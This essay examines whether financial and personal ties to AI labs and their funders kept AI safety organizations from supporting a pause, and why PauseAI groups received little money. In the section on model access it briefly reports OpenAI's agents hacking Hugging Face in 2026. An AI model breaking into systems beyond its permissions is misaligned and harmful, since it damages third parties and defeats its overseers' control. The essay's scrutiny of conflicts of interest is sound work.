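In April 2024 a reader, Adam Scholl, suggested that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would personally lose the most money in a pause. Scholl asked whether he was doing anything about it, such as selling shares. Karnofsky replied under *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) that his wife was not planning to sell all her shares. He said the decision was hers and the shares carried important voting rights.

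Karnofsky has objected to people inferring his opinion on particular issues from his marriage to Amodei, because they have been wrong more than once. He has not claimed that the marriage has no effect on his views.

Karnofsky's power over grants was also shrinking in 2023. Alexander Berger, his co-chief executive since 2021, ran Open Philanthropy while Karnofsky was on leave. Berger became sole chief executive that July, as Karnofsky announced in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (2023). So Karnofsky was not running the organization day to day while PauseAI was getting started.

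Yet he still had, or appeared to have, some influence. One advantage he saw in leaving for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, in 2024 was "less ambiguity about my role" in Coefficient Giving's funding decisions. By February 2025 he was working for Anthropic, and he is still listed on Coefficient Giving's board.

The marriage could have affected Karnofsky through money, through loyalty, or because he heard Anthropic's side more than any other. It could also have affected his colleagues. A grantmaker might well hesitate to fund a campaign against a company run by a founder's wife and brother-in-law, even if Karnofsky never mentioned it.

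### Moves from funder to lab

Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy from 2019 until the autumn of 2025, when he joined Anthropic to help write the principles for how Claude should think and behave. In a farewell post, he wrote that he expected those principles to matter more as models became superhuman, and that he thought his background in philosophy suited the work. He also wanted to learn how a lab operated after years of writing about the labs from a distance. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but was less sure of this than he wanted to be.

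In the same post, Carlsmith put the chance that the labs' technology would destroy humanity's future in double digits. He believed that neither Anthropic nor any other developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any of them try yet. He supported "capability restraint," meaning limiting frontier development or even halting it indefinitely, preferably through enforceable global agreements.

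He nevertheless gave several reasons for working inside a lab. He did not think people worried about AI should work only on restraint, since someone also has to use the time a pause would provide to work out how to make AI safe. He thought a lab could promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. He did not think Anthropic should shut down on its own in the current situation, though he could imagine a time when it should leave the race.

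Carlsmith was open about his support for restraint when he moved to Anthropic, but he accepted some limits on what he could say afterward. He needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there. He can write freely about other subjects, including AI in general, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also agreed to keep the company's communications staff informally updated. He showed his farewell post to communications staff at both organizations before publishing it.

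He also discussed how the job might change his beliefs through social pressure, a possible echo chamber, his salary, and shares that could make him reluctant to harm Anthropic's business. His answer to the last two was to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. Some readers were not reassured. One commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* argued that even honorable people tend to rationalize when the risks are ambiguous, which is why society prefers powerful people not to have extreme conflicts of interest.

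A move in 2025 cannot explain what Open Philanthropy did in 2023, but the hope of a lab job could have mattered earlier, because people who want to work for a company have a reason not to campaign against it. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that some of the people he tries to hire think safety work at a big AI company would be about as useful as grantmaking. The companies could pay them millions of dollars a year. The letter also reports that two other senior AI researchers, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, left. Berger pointed to independent research groups as good places for safety work, so people who left the funder did not have to join a lab.

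Lab jobs also matter to the programs that train safety researchers. In 2019 Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 to a student project that grew into MATS, a fellowship with several rounds a year of around 100 places each. Its former fellows make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the largest AI companies, according to Berger's letter. If a program like this called on those companies to stop, they might hire fewer of its graduates.

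### Access to models

Groups that test AI models for dangerous abilities often need the lab's permission, especially before a model's release, and the lab can refuse the next time they ask. The Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before it came out in March 2023, so at least one safety organization had this kind of access to lose when the pause letter appeared.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then chose Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving helped to start, as one of two outside groups to analyze the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Because of that grant, Redwood does not need OpenAI's money, but it needed OpenAI's cooperation to examine the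 breach properly.

An evaluator could decide to keep quiet about a pause even if no lab threatened it, so this kind of influence would be hard to detect from outside. It would also affect only some organizations, because a group that lobbies politicians or runs advertisements doesn't need access to unreleased models.

### Money expected from the labs' shareholders

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. It ended its first day worth about $1.76 trillion but had fallen closer to $1 trillion by November 28 (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

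Charities hope to receive more than the founders' pledges. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has matched donations by its staff, and that for early employees it gave three dollars' worth for every dollar donated. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing price, into a public benefit fund. It has ruled out using those shares for lobbying or political giving, which would exclude much pause advocacy regardless of the fund managers' views on a pause.

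The $40 billion a year often mentioned in reports about Coefficient Giving is a rough projection of what all the new AI wealth might add to charity, for causes that range from malaria to animal welfare. A summary attached to Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, could easily mislead a reader into thinking that Coefficient Giving itself expects to receive that much.

The arithmetic comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated in May 2026 that the two companies' listings would create about $370 billion in charitable assets. If the owners gave away 10 percent of that each year, they would spend $37 billion a year. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger rounded the assets to $400 billion, which gives $40 billion a year. He thought both inputs were reasonable but very uncertain.

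The 10 percent figure is the weaker assumption. In the same discussion, Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, said that wealthy people have tended to give only 1 to 1.5 percent a year. At that rate, $400 billion would produce $4 billion to $6 billion a year. Reich also thought the projection could be too low, because donors who expect AI to transform the world within a decade might want to spend their money before it does.

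Coefficient Giving would handle only part of this money. The OpenAI Foundation holds roughly half of the projected assets, and Berger does not expect it to follow his advice. Across all the new donors, he expects well under half to defer to organizations like his. He told Smith that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he had basically no idea how much it would grow.

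Coefficient Giving has nonetheless prepared for new donors. In 2025 it expanded the team that works with them from two people to ten. Of the more than $1 billion it directed that year, over $200 million came from sources other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Berger warned in his March 2026 letter that working with more donors would tempt the organization to become more cautious. A cautious funder would have an obvious reason to avoid a campaign to halt the work of its donors' own company, though Berger was not writing about pause campaigns.

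This prospect cannot explain why anyone was silent in March 2023, when no funder could have counted on a $1.5 trillion listing and Open Philanthropy depended mainly on one couple's fortune. Karnofsky's comment that month shows that at least one founder had already pledged most of her shares, so people close to Anthropic could have expected some donations eventually. But the shares were worth far less then, and any donations were years away.

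If expected donations keep organizations quiet, the effect should have been strongest in 2026. Nolan reports that some prominent safety figures openly broke with Anthropic in the months before its listing. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over safety concerns. These critics may not have been hoping for grants from Anthropic's shareholders, so their criticism is little evidence of how organizations that were hoping for grants behaved.

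## Who says these ties kept safety organizations quiet, and what is the evidence?

The four people best known for saying that lab ties kept safety organizations quiet are all explaining someone else's motives. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US raised the idea of a pause with a funder and was turned down. Connor Leahy accused colleagues of hiding what they believed. Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organizer, wrote a critical history of the field's support for Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety described what other groups thought in private. The most useful testimony would come from someone who led a safety organization, wanted it to back a pause, and held back for fear of losing a lab's money or goodwill. None of the four was in that position. Their accounts are stronger evidence the closer they were to a decision, and they bear directly on the charge only if that decision was about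 a pause.

### Elmore and Open Philanthropy

Elmore spent about ten years as an organizer in effective altruism, first at Harvard and then while working for the research group Rethink Priorities. She says she had to quit her job there to campaign for a pause. At the end of 2025 she told effective altruists that Open Philanthropy had given her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause, either as a policy or as a cause to campaign for. She said she now knew that its staff had done this to serve Anthropic's interests. She believes they lied to her and tried to make her feel stupid so that she would drop the subject.

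Elmore is a named, first-hand witness to the refusal, and she is talking about a pause, so her account is better evidence than most of what follows. She inferred the motive later and did not explain what convinced her. She also did not name the staff or repeat their reasons, so nobody else can judge whether the reasons were nonsensical.

A funder that gives bad reasons for a decision may well have other reasons it would rather not give, but those need not involve Anthropic. Grantmakers seldom tell someone they doubt she is the right person to lead a campaign, and a grantmaker who fears trouble with politicians may be just as vague. Elmore was also writing two years later, after she had broken with the community.

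Elmore gave an earlier account, closer to the events, in a proposal on Manifund, a site where donors can fund projects directly. She wrote that she was appalled by some of what people told her when she began looking into pause work, and that several of them said they were afraid. The account is second-hand and the people are anonymous, but it suggests that she heard these fears at the start and did not invent them years later to explain a disappointment.

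The proposal also offers a theory of how the labs could have quieted people without threatening anyone. Elmore had worked in animal welfare, where groups such as The Humane League negotiate with companies over issues like cage size. She thought they succeeded partly because louder groups, such as PETA and Direct Action Everywhere, were publicly making much stronger demands. AI safety groups were trying to negotiate with the labs without any such outside pressure, which left them dependent on the labs' goodwill. A group that depends on a lab's goodwill has a reason to avoid offending the lab, even if nobody has asked it to.

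### What Elmore's readers replied

Elmore's 2025 message led to a long argument. One reader thought the disagreement was more mundane than she made it sound. The reader said people differed about how well a pause movement would work, how the public would receive it, how much safety work was possible inside the labs, and how likely a catastrophe was. These questions were so uncertain, in the reader's view, that reasonable people would naturally answer them differently.

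Elmore answered that those questions looked simple only to people who took the community's assumptions for granted. She said that most of effective altruists' reasons for dismissing a pause came down to the damage that supporting one might do to their reputation with the industry and their access to it. This is her summary of many conversations, and she may have heard what she expected to hear. If it is accurate, though, these people openly counted damage to their relations with the labs as a reason not to support a pause, because their plan depended on good relations. Lab ties could then have delayed their support without any concealment, which makes her summary more informative than her accusation of lying.

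Another reader pointed out that a decision not to fund a group could reflect anything from strong opposition to a judgment that the group fell just short of the funder's standard. A third, who had never taken money from the funder and did not expect to seek a job at a lab, said that Elmore had failed to persuade them. If honest doubt explains the slow support for a pause, we should expect to find skeptics like this with no obvious tie. But this reader also thought AI was very unlikely to end the world, which makes them a poor comparison for a safety organization that considers extinction a serious possibility.

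Some readers agreed with Elmore. One argued that people hoping for a large salary at Anthropic had a strong reason not to make a fuss, but gave no example of anyone who had kept quiet for that reason.

Ordinary members of the movement seem to have been friendlier to Elmore than its leaders. PauseAI US had ranked high in a 2024 vote by effective altruists on where to donate, though not quite high enough to win money. Elmore agreed that younger and less involved members tended to like the idea of a pause. She said the resistance came from the core community around San Francisco, whose members work on AI safety full time. If she is right, support for a pause was weakest among the people who lived and worked closest to the labs. Lab ties could explain this pattern, but it could also have arisen because people who had already decided to work with the labs moved there.

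### The funder's side

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have answered Elmore publicly. It did answer a related charge in 2023, when reporters asked about its support for AI advisers placed in congressional offices. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, denied that the organization, its funders or its grantees were "motivated by pecuniary interests" and said that many of its AI policy grantees did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe. His denial covers financial motives, but not a grantmaker's possible wish to protect a friendship or keep some influence over a lab.

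Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who sat on Anthropic's board until 2024, has acknowledged a different limit on the funder's AI work. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, he wrote that Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money, had indicated that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He called the boundaries somewhat fuzzy but much narrower than a critic had claimed. This restriction concerned party politics, not the labs, but it shows that the donors' preferences could close off an area of work without the people in that area knowing exactly what was excluded.

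A commenter in the same discussion argued that such a dominant funder should be quite open about what it will not support, so that other donors can fill the gap and people do not move into work that nobody will pay for. The same argument applies to work on a pause. Karnofsky published his own views in October 2023, but he no longer ran the organization by then. If Open Philanthropy had explained why it would not explore a pause, others could have compared its reasons with what Elmore says she heard.

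### The accusation of lying

In October 2023 Leahy, then head of the AI startup Conjecture, and a co-author who goes by Gabe published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They argued that people in AI safety who thought AI development should stop were hiding that belief to keep their influence with labs and politicians. This complaint about a whole community was broader than Elmore's, which was about one funder.

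Much of the response was about the word "lying." Some readers objected that leaving something out is not a lie. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up by one of the original authors, called that defense disappointing. The distinction affects what could count as proof. A critic can quote a false statement, but to show that someone left out a belief, the critic needs to know what that person was saying in private.

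Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where much of this argument took place, discussed the accusation with another user, OliviaJ, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. They disputed the charge of lying but agreed with much of the criticism, including that people who don't state their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest. For example, if twenty experts privately favor a halt but only one says so publicly, that one looks like a crank.

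If silence spreads this way, comparing people who have lab ties with people who don't would be a weaker test of the charge. Suppose ties keep ten prominent researchers quiet, and another thirty with no ties then keep quiet because nobody prominent has spoken. The two groups would look equally quiet, and an observer might conclude that the ties made no difference, even though they caused the silence in both.

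People can also conceal their views for reasons unrelated to labs. A participant in the 2023 debate who had worked in Washington recalled that people there commonly withheld information for strategic reasons, told others what they would want to hear, or decided it was safer not to discuss their beliefs at all. This is first-hand testimony, but it concerns concealment from officials rather than labs. A group might hide its support for a halt from a senator's staff for fear of sounding extreme, whether or not it had ties to a lab. Leahy and his co-author were complaining about both audiences, so even if they were right about how much people concealed, that would not tell us how much of it the labs caused.

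Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, is a good test of their accusation because he had close ties to Anthropic. He had worked with Dario Amodei at OpenAI, and in 2023 he joined the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors. About a month later he published a defense of responsible scaling policies. In it he also wrote that a durable, global and well-enforced pause that included hardware would reduce the risk further than even very good policies of that kind. He said this publicly at about the time when critics were accusing people like him of hiding it.

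The critics have a better case about emphasis. Christiano's remark about a pause was a reservation in an argument for scaling policies, which Anthropic's policy staff were promoting to officials in the United States and Britain. Before the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, leading companies were under pressure to describe their own scaling policies, and OpenAI and DeepMind soon produced them. An official following these events could easily have missed that Christiano, one of the leading advocates of scaling policies, thought a pause would be safer.

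The critics may also have discouraged candor. Conjecture's campaign used Amodei's own statements about the risk of extinction to argue against scaling policies. Some people in the debate objected that this would teach the heads of other labs to say less. Others replied that anyone building such a dangerous technology owes the public an honest estimate, however opponents use it. Both views can be right, because lab heads can have a duty to speak and still be penalized for doing so.

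### Ellen's history of misplaced trust

The details of Christiano's piece and of the lobbying for scaling policies come from *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (Ellen, 2025). Ellen has worked with AI Safety Camp, a program for new researchers. He writes that the safety community broadly supported Anthropic's founders, and that prominent people encouraged engineers to apply for jobs there. He now considers that support a mistake. He also warns that his analysis is not balanced, because he wanted to make a case against Anthropic that he thought was missing.

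Most of that case concerns how fast AI has advanced. Ellen draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao to argue that Amodei and his colleagues did much to speed up the field when they built GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and again when they started a competitor. None of this shows that anyone suppressed support for a pause.

Ellen offers an explanation for why people might not have wanted a pause or slowdown. The researchers scaling up these models were known and trusted for their work on safety, and they told their friends that they were making the models safe. He thinks this made it hard for the community to see what was happening. If people at Meta with no interest in safety had done the same work, he writes, "we could at least know where we stand." On this account, people kept quiet because they believed, partly out of friendship, that their friends would use a lead responsibly. They need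 not have feared Anthropic.

Ellen's material from the spring of 2023 shows both the trust and the conflict of interest. In March, the month of the pause letter, Anthropic said it had finished the first version of Claude a year earlier and had chosen to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public. A sympathetic reader could take that as proof that Anthropic was not racing. In April the press obtained an investor presentation in which Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day.

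Anthropic was therefore raising money for the kind of model that the pause letter was meant to stop. Ellen notes that some people in the safety community did voice concern when the plan leaked.

Ellen also recalls that some policy people he knew were so worried about the promotion of scaling policies that they traveled to argue against them. Around the same time, he says, the organizers of a petition for an AI treaty published a weaker version of the original text because they wanted as many leading figures as possible to sign. He names neither the organizers nor the leading figures, who might have feared for their relations with the labs or thought the original treaty was a bad idea.

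In 2025, he observed that many writers on LessWrong publicly supported Anthropic's safety work, while others privately raised concerns about its early release of models and its lobbying. He does not report a similar gap between what people said publicly and privately about a pause.

Yet Ellen himself quotes several people who criticized Anthropic openly. Simeon Campos of SaferAI wrote that scaling policies painted a rosy and misleading picture of the risks. Habryka objected that the name "responsible scaling policy" implied that continued scaling was normal for a lab. In 2024 Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute accused the company of "a cynical procedural move" against SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent catastrophes from the largest models. Campos and Tegmark had also signed the pause letter, so they may have been bolder than most of their colleagues or less dependent on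 the labs.

A few well-connected people could have influenced many others through deference. Elmore says that many effective altruists deferred to Open Philanthropy. A participant in the 2023 debate described spending years recruiting for a secret research program without the expertise to judge its quality, trusting a colleague who in turn trusted Eliezer Yudkowsky. Deference was clearly a habit in the field, but it would have spread whatever opinions the most admired people held, including those of Yudkowsky, who now wants the labs shut down.

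### The MisAnthropic Statement

The most recent testimony came with *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on Anthropic that appeared on November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for regulation that suits it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject what they call its reckless attempt to amass power.

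According to *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the center led the effort, and more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. In its earlier press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), the center said only that it had "joined" a coalition. Hendrycks was therefore speaking as the organizer when he described how other groups had reacted.

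Hendrycks said that "numerous" safety groups agreed with the statement privately but feared for their relationships or funding. This is the most direct claim by a named leader that such ties were keeping safety organizations quiet. He was in a good position to know, since an organizer hears from the people who decline. But he did not name the groups, say how many there were, or describe a threat from Anthropic or any donor.

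There are reasons to be cautious about what such groups tell an organizer. People who turn down a request often say they agree in principle and blame their circumstances, because that is kinder than saying they dislike the proposal. The organizer of an open letter would also rather believe that people didn't sign because they were afraid than because they disagreed. Hendrycks himself has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

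The groups might also have agreed with much of the statement but objected to signing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signatories included accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. One was Guillaume Verdon, who founded the best-known accelerationist movement. Hendrycks said members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything." The complaint about self-serving regulation may have appealed to people who oppose any AI regulation. A safety group that had spent years asking for regulation could have been uncomfortable with both the wording and the other signatories.

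Others may have thought the condemnation too simple. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with bold stands that required substantial sacrifice, but calls other things it has done deeply disappointing. He writes that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment." Someone who holds that view could refuse to sign for reasons other than fear.

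The statement does not ask for a pause. The closest connection is a charge the center made alongside it, reported by Constantin, that Anthropic removed its promises to pause unilaterally from its responsible scaling policy in February 2026. Those promises committed Anthropic to pause only under certain conditions, and a group could object to their removal without wanting all frontier development to stop.

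Many heads of safety organizations did sign, including Tegmark; Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute; Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and Leahy, now at ControlAI, and its founder, Andrea Miotti. Elmore and PauseAI's Maxime Fournes both signed, although PauseAI had publicly broken with her group that year. Most of these people lead organizations that campaign for a halt or a ban, so they had already given up any goodwill they might have lost by signing. Mark Nitzberg is a more interesting case because he runs a university research center, the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

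Money from an Anthropic shareholder did not keep every safety organization quiet. Elmore says Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund backs her group. But Tallinn signed the pause letter himself, so his grantees had little reason to fear he would punish them for wanting to restrain the labs. An organization hoping for donations from Anthropic's employees could not be as confident that its donors would tolerate that position.

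About ninety names are shown publicly. The heads of Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests models and needs the labs' cooperation to do so, are not among them. They could be among the 900 or so names not shown. If they declined, they do not appear to have explained why publicly.

METR has much to lose, yet it has still questioned Anthropic. Weeks before the company's listing, METR raised doubts about the method behind Anthropic's risk report, and Mowshowitz covers them. But evaluators are expected to criticize methods. Calling the whole company unsafe just before its listing would have been a much greater risk to the relationship.

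### How far the testimony reaches back to 2023

Hendrycks's claim is believable for late 2026, when charities were hoping for a share of the largest fortune the field had ever been close to and were being asked to denounce its source by name. Some groups probably stayed away for that reason, but without names or numbers, nobody can say how many.

Even so, a group could be afraid to attack Anthropic as unsafe in November 2026 without being afraid to support a slowdown. The biggest labs, including Anthropic, had endorsed slower development in September, so a group could ask for a slowdown that autumn without upsetting anyone at the company. In the spring of 2023, the labs had made no such endorsement, and the pause letter directly challenged their plans. A group could therefore lose the labs' goodwill by supporting a pause.

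The fear about funding is hard to apply to 2023, when charities could not yet expect large donations from Anthropic's staff. The comparable fear then would have been of displeasing Open Philanthropy. Elmore describes that funder's refusal to explore a pause, but neither she nor the other three describe an organization that lost a grant or received a warning for supporting a pause. A group could still have worried about this, but the worry would leave little evidence, so it is hard to prove or rule out.

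In 2022, people told Katja Grace that campaigning against AI progress would betray friends at the labs. Elmore heard that people were afraid when she began her pause work, and she later reported that effective altruists worried about their access to the industry. Hendrycks also heard concerns about relationships in 2026. These three did not all have the same complaint or target, but they heard similar things years apart. It is fair to conclude that the wish to stay on good terms with the labs discouraged some people from supporting a pause in 2023.

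Their evidence does not show that this wish decided any particular organization's position, or how long a delay it caused. In 2023 Hendrycks's center wrote a warning that the heads of the labs were willing to sign, and the center did not ask for a slowdown until later. Hendrycks could settle this case, because he knows whether concern for those signatures, or for the relationships behind them, was part of the reason the center did not ask sooner.

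## Why did pause campaigns receive so little money?

The two PauseAI groups run on very little money compared with other AI safety organizations. In June 2026, PauseAI reported that it had worked in more than 15 countries on less than $600,000 since 2023, or under $200,000 a year. Its money was due to run out that October. It needed $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to fill out its team and start chapters in Asia, and about $3.5 million to run its first paid campaigns.

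PauseAI US has a separate, larger budget. At the end of 2025, in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore projected spending $440,000 a year, about the same as the year before. In November 2024, she had expected to spend roughly $295,000 a year, nearly all of it on salaries for a staff of three. Her fundraising goal then was $150,000, enough to last until the middle of 2025.

Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, but that total includes causes such as global health, so its individual AI grants make a fairer comparison. Its $36 million grant to Redwood Research would pay for both PauseAI groups for more than 50 years at their recent rates of spending. Manifund's database of AI safety grants lists five grants from Coefficient Giving, worth $23.1 million in total, to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in newsrooms to cover AI. That is about 38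 times what PauseAI has received from all its donors.

A volunteer campaign costs less to run than a research group, so some funding gap is natural. A small income can also mean that a group seldom asked for money. Elmore said in 2024 that PauseAI US had not needed to do much dedicated fundraising until then. She had never raised money before, and she did all the fundraising herself. PauseAI had no fundraiser on staff either, and wants to hire one so that it is never again "one grant away from closing."

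When a reader suggested in the same discussion that major funders were unenthusiastic about PauseAI US, Elmore replied that her group had many funders and no particular trouble raising money for an organization at its stage. She thought it was probably healthier than charities that got all their money from Open Philanthropy, because its income was more varied and it kept control of its mission. She does not say that Open Philanthropy's refusal left the group short of money.

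### Who did pay

The Future of Life Institute supports both PauseAI groups. Its May 2026 grant notice, *PauseAI US*, lists $200,000, which would cover about 45 percent of the projected yearly budget of Elmore's group.

Tax filings collected on Grantable's page *PauseAI US* list one more grant, $100,000 in 2024 from Manifold for Charity, the nonprofit behind Manifund, where Elmore had posted her appeal. The filing gives the purpose as "PauseAI US 2025 through Q2," the period her appeal covered. The money therefore probably came from individuals who answered the appeal, and may not reflect a grantmaker's decision to fund the group. One of them gave a bitcoin, then worth about $90,000, and expressed disappointment that the big funders were still overwhelmingly focused on technical safety work.

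The Survival and Flourishing Fund's support has been less steady. Elmore reported in 2024 that the fund had given PauseAI US several "speculation grants", which it awards outside its main round. The fund then gave her nothing in the main round, which she had not expected, and the group had only enough money to last until the end of the year. By late 2025 she was again naming the fund among her supporters.

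The simplest charge against funders is that people who own part of a lab will not pay for a campaign against labs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not fit this charge well, since its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, invested in Anthropic, yet Elmore reports support from the fund. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Dustin Moskovitz's fortunes both depend heavily on AI. If so, both men stood to lose from a pause, but Elmore reports a refusal only from the organization built with Moskovitz's money.

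Ordinary doubts about PauseAI US, or stronger competition that year, seem more likely than loyalty to the labs to explain why Tallinn's fund gave Elmore nothing in its 2024 main round. The fund had already paid for her work several times, and Tallinn had signed the pause letter. He leaves much of the choice to assessors, however, and Elmore thought that they might be more biased toward the industry than they realized, which could also explain the decision. If one enthusiastic assessor could still secure a grant in 2024, as in at least one earlier round, then no assessor who was free to support PauseAI US wanted to do so strongly enough.

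A refusal by one funder can also discourage others. One reader of Elmore's 2024 appeal asked what the funders had told her, since a refusal by a well-informed funder may be a reason for others not to give. The reader also warned that a community that relies too much on a few grantmakers' opinions could miss good opportunities. Suppose Open Philanthropy had turned Elmore away to protect its relations with Anthropic, and smaller donors had taken this as a judgment of her competence. The tie would then have cost her group donations from people who had no ties themselves. This loss would not appear in grant records, which do not list donors who decided against giving.

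### Were the groups too weak to fund?

Funders without lab ties might still have thought the campaign groups did poor work. People in effective altruism often made that criticism, sometimes about the groups' tone. One critic accused PauseAI of juvenile stunts that made AI safety advocates look less serious, and said its protesters called Sam Altman and Dario Amodei evil. When others asked for evidence, the critic linked to a protest video but conceded that nobody in it said "evil." The protesters had chanted that OpenAI, Anthropic and the French lab Mistral suck, and that Demis Hassabis and Amodei were reckless. Another reader thought "reckless" was pretty tame for a protest. The critic still believed such chants would look ridiculous to people who knew little about AI.

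A different critic thought PauseAI was imitating the climate movement without understanding how movements work. The critic argued that AI protesters lacked the scientific consensus that climate protesters had, so blockading an AI company's office was like staging a climate blockade in the mid-nineteenth century. The comparison is weaker now that so many leading scientists have warned of extinction from AI. In the United States, blockades are also the tactic of Stop AI, whose founders Elmore had expelled from PauseAI US. Their reputation may still have hurt PauseAI US.

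The same critic expected a broad coalition against AI to drift toward policies that strengthened the biggest companies or had little to do with extinction, such as limits on image generators. Elmore's members include artists worried about copyright, actors worried about digital copies of themselves, and climate activists. She answered that all of them gain if nobody builds more powerful models, so they do not have to compete over priorities. Her argument holds only while the coalition keeps asking for a pause. PauseAI later adopted rules to prevent drift. Its national chapters must accept shared documents, and the central organization can take away their right to use the name.

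Some critics objected to amateurs interfering in professional work. One person compared AI policy to a professional soccer match in which a beginner tries to join the team, and the professionals have to guard against the beginner's mistakes instead of scoring. A supporter of a pause replied that nobody on the team was really trying to score. Someone else called that "completely false" but said they could not explain why. If the professionals' best work was confidential, outsiders could not check whether they were achieving more than PauseAI was.

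The staff's lobbying experience was another concern. In November 2024 a reader who trusted PauseAI US to run protests asked why it would be good at lobbying, and what it would add when groups such as the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety were already talking to policymakers. Felix De Simone, who ran the lobbying, replied that he had met about 60 state legislative offices during environmental campaigns in Massachusetts and California, and that both states had passed the bills he worked on. He said he had spoken to 16 congressional offices in Washington since August and planned to reach more than 50 others within six months.

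Elmore acknowledged that De Simone was too young to have many years of experience, but said the group's authority with politicians came from grassroots support, not prestige. Elmore added that its blunt demand would make more moderate groups' requests seem safe. The group also focused on a treaty, while the two groups the reader had named worked mostly on domestic regulation. A grantmaker could reasonably have considered the group's record promising but thin.

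Critics also had reason to complain that nobody could measure what the campaigns achieved. PauseAI says it had no figures for how many people took part in its campaigns until it introduced a tool for emailing politicians, after a change of leadership in December 2025. Before that change, around twenty people shared the leadership, different ones came to each meeting, and they made decisions on a sprawling chat server. PauseAI now has a small paid executive team that reports to a board.

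It also has more results to list. In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of several AI companies, in what PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest to date. Eight members of the European Parliament attended its Brussels conference that month. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that the British group proposed and helped organize a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, sent every member of Parliament a memo, and drafted some of the speeches.

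These are mostly activities, and it is hard to know what they changed. The debate took place in Westminster Hall, where members discuss a subject without passing laws. PauseAI's best claim to have influenced policy is that its Brussels conference led Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, to suggest conditional limits on AI development beyond certain capability levels. That would be a conditional pause, but so far it is one politician's suggestion.

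*AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 essay supporting the campaigns, responds to people who mock small protests. It argues that almost no major safety organization had done any activism or coalition building, and that PauseAI was until recently the only exception its author knew of. The essay also complains that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington, although more people than that work in AI safety. The march is named after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

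People who say they want a pause, and who object to the protests only because they are small, have no good reason for staying home. Staying home is consistent for someone who thinks protests do harm. Campaigners who say they speak for the public also cannot blame low turnout on a few thousand specialists.

PauseAI may have had a worse reputation than it deserved. In *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee of one of the movement's training conferences was surprised by how reasonable its strategy was, including its commitment to nonviolence and its work toward a treaty. The attendee was also impressed that local organizers staffed festivals and repeatedly went back to the same representatives. Few people who dislike protest movements would spend several days at such a conference, so most skeptics have not seen this for themselves.

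Confusion between the two PauseAI groups did not help fundraising. When PauseAI asked for money in June 2026, it said little about PauseAI US except that it was a distinct entity with a different approach. One reader thought nobody could assess PauseAI without knowing the history the two groups shared, and found a staff member's first answer evasive. The staff member asked for a few days to get the facts right. Another reader asked whether PauseAI had told its volunteers that the money might run out in October. A cautious grantmaker would notice questions like these, whatever its view of a pause.

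### Weak because unfunded

When PauseAI began in 2023, it consisted of one founder and a chat server. Funders had little to judge it by, so doubts about the group were more reasonable then than in 2026. But Open Philanthropy sometimes funded unproven people. According to its chief executive, Alexander Berger, it made an early grant of $250,000 to the student project that grew into the MATS fellowship. That is more than PauseAI has received in an average year. So inexperience alone was not enough to deter Open Philanthropy.

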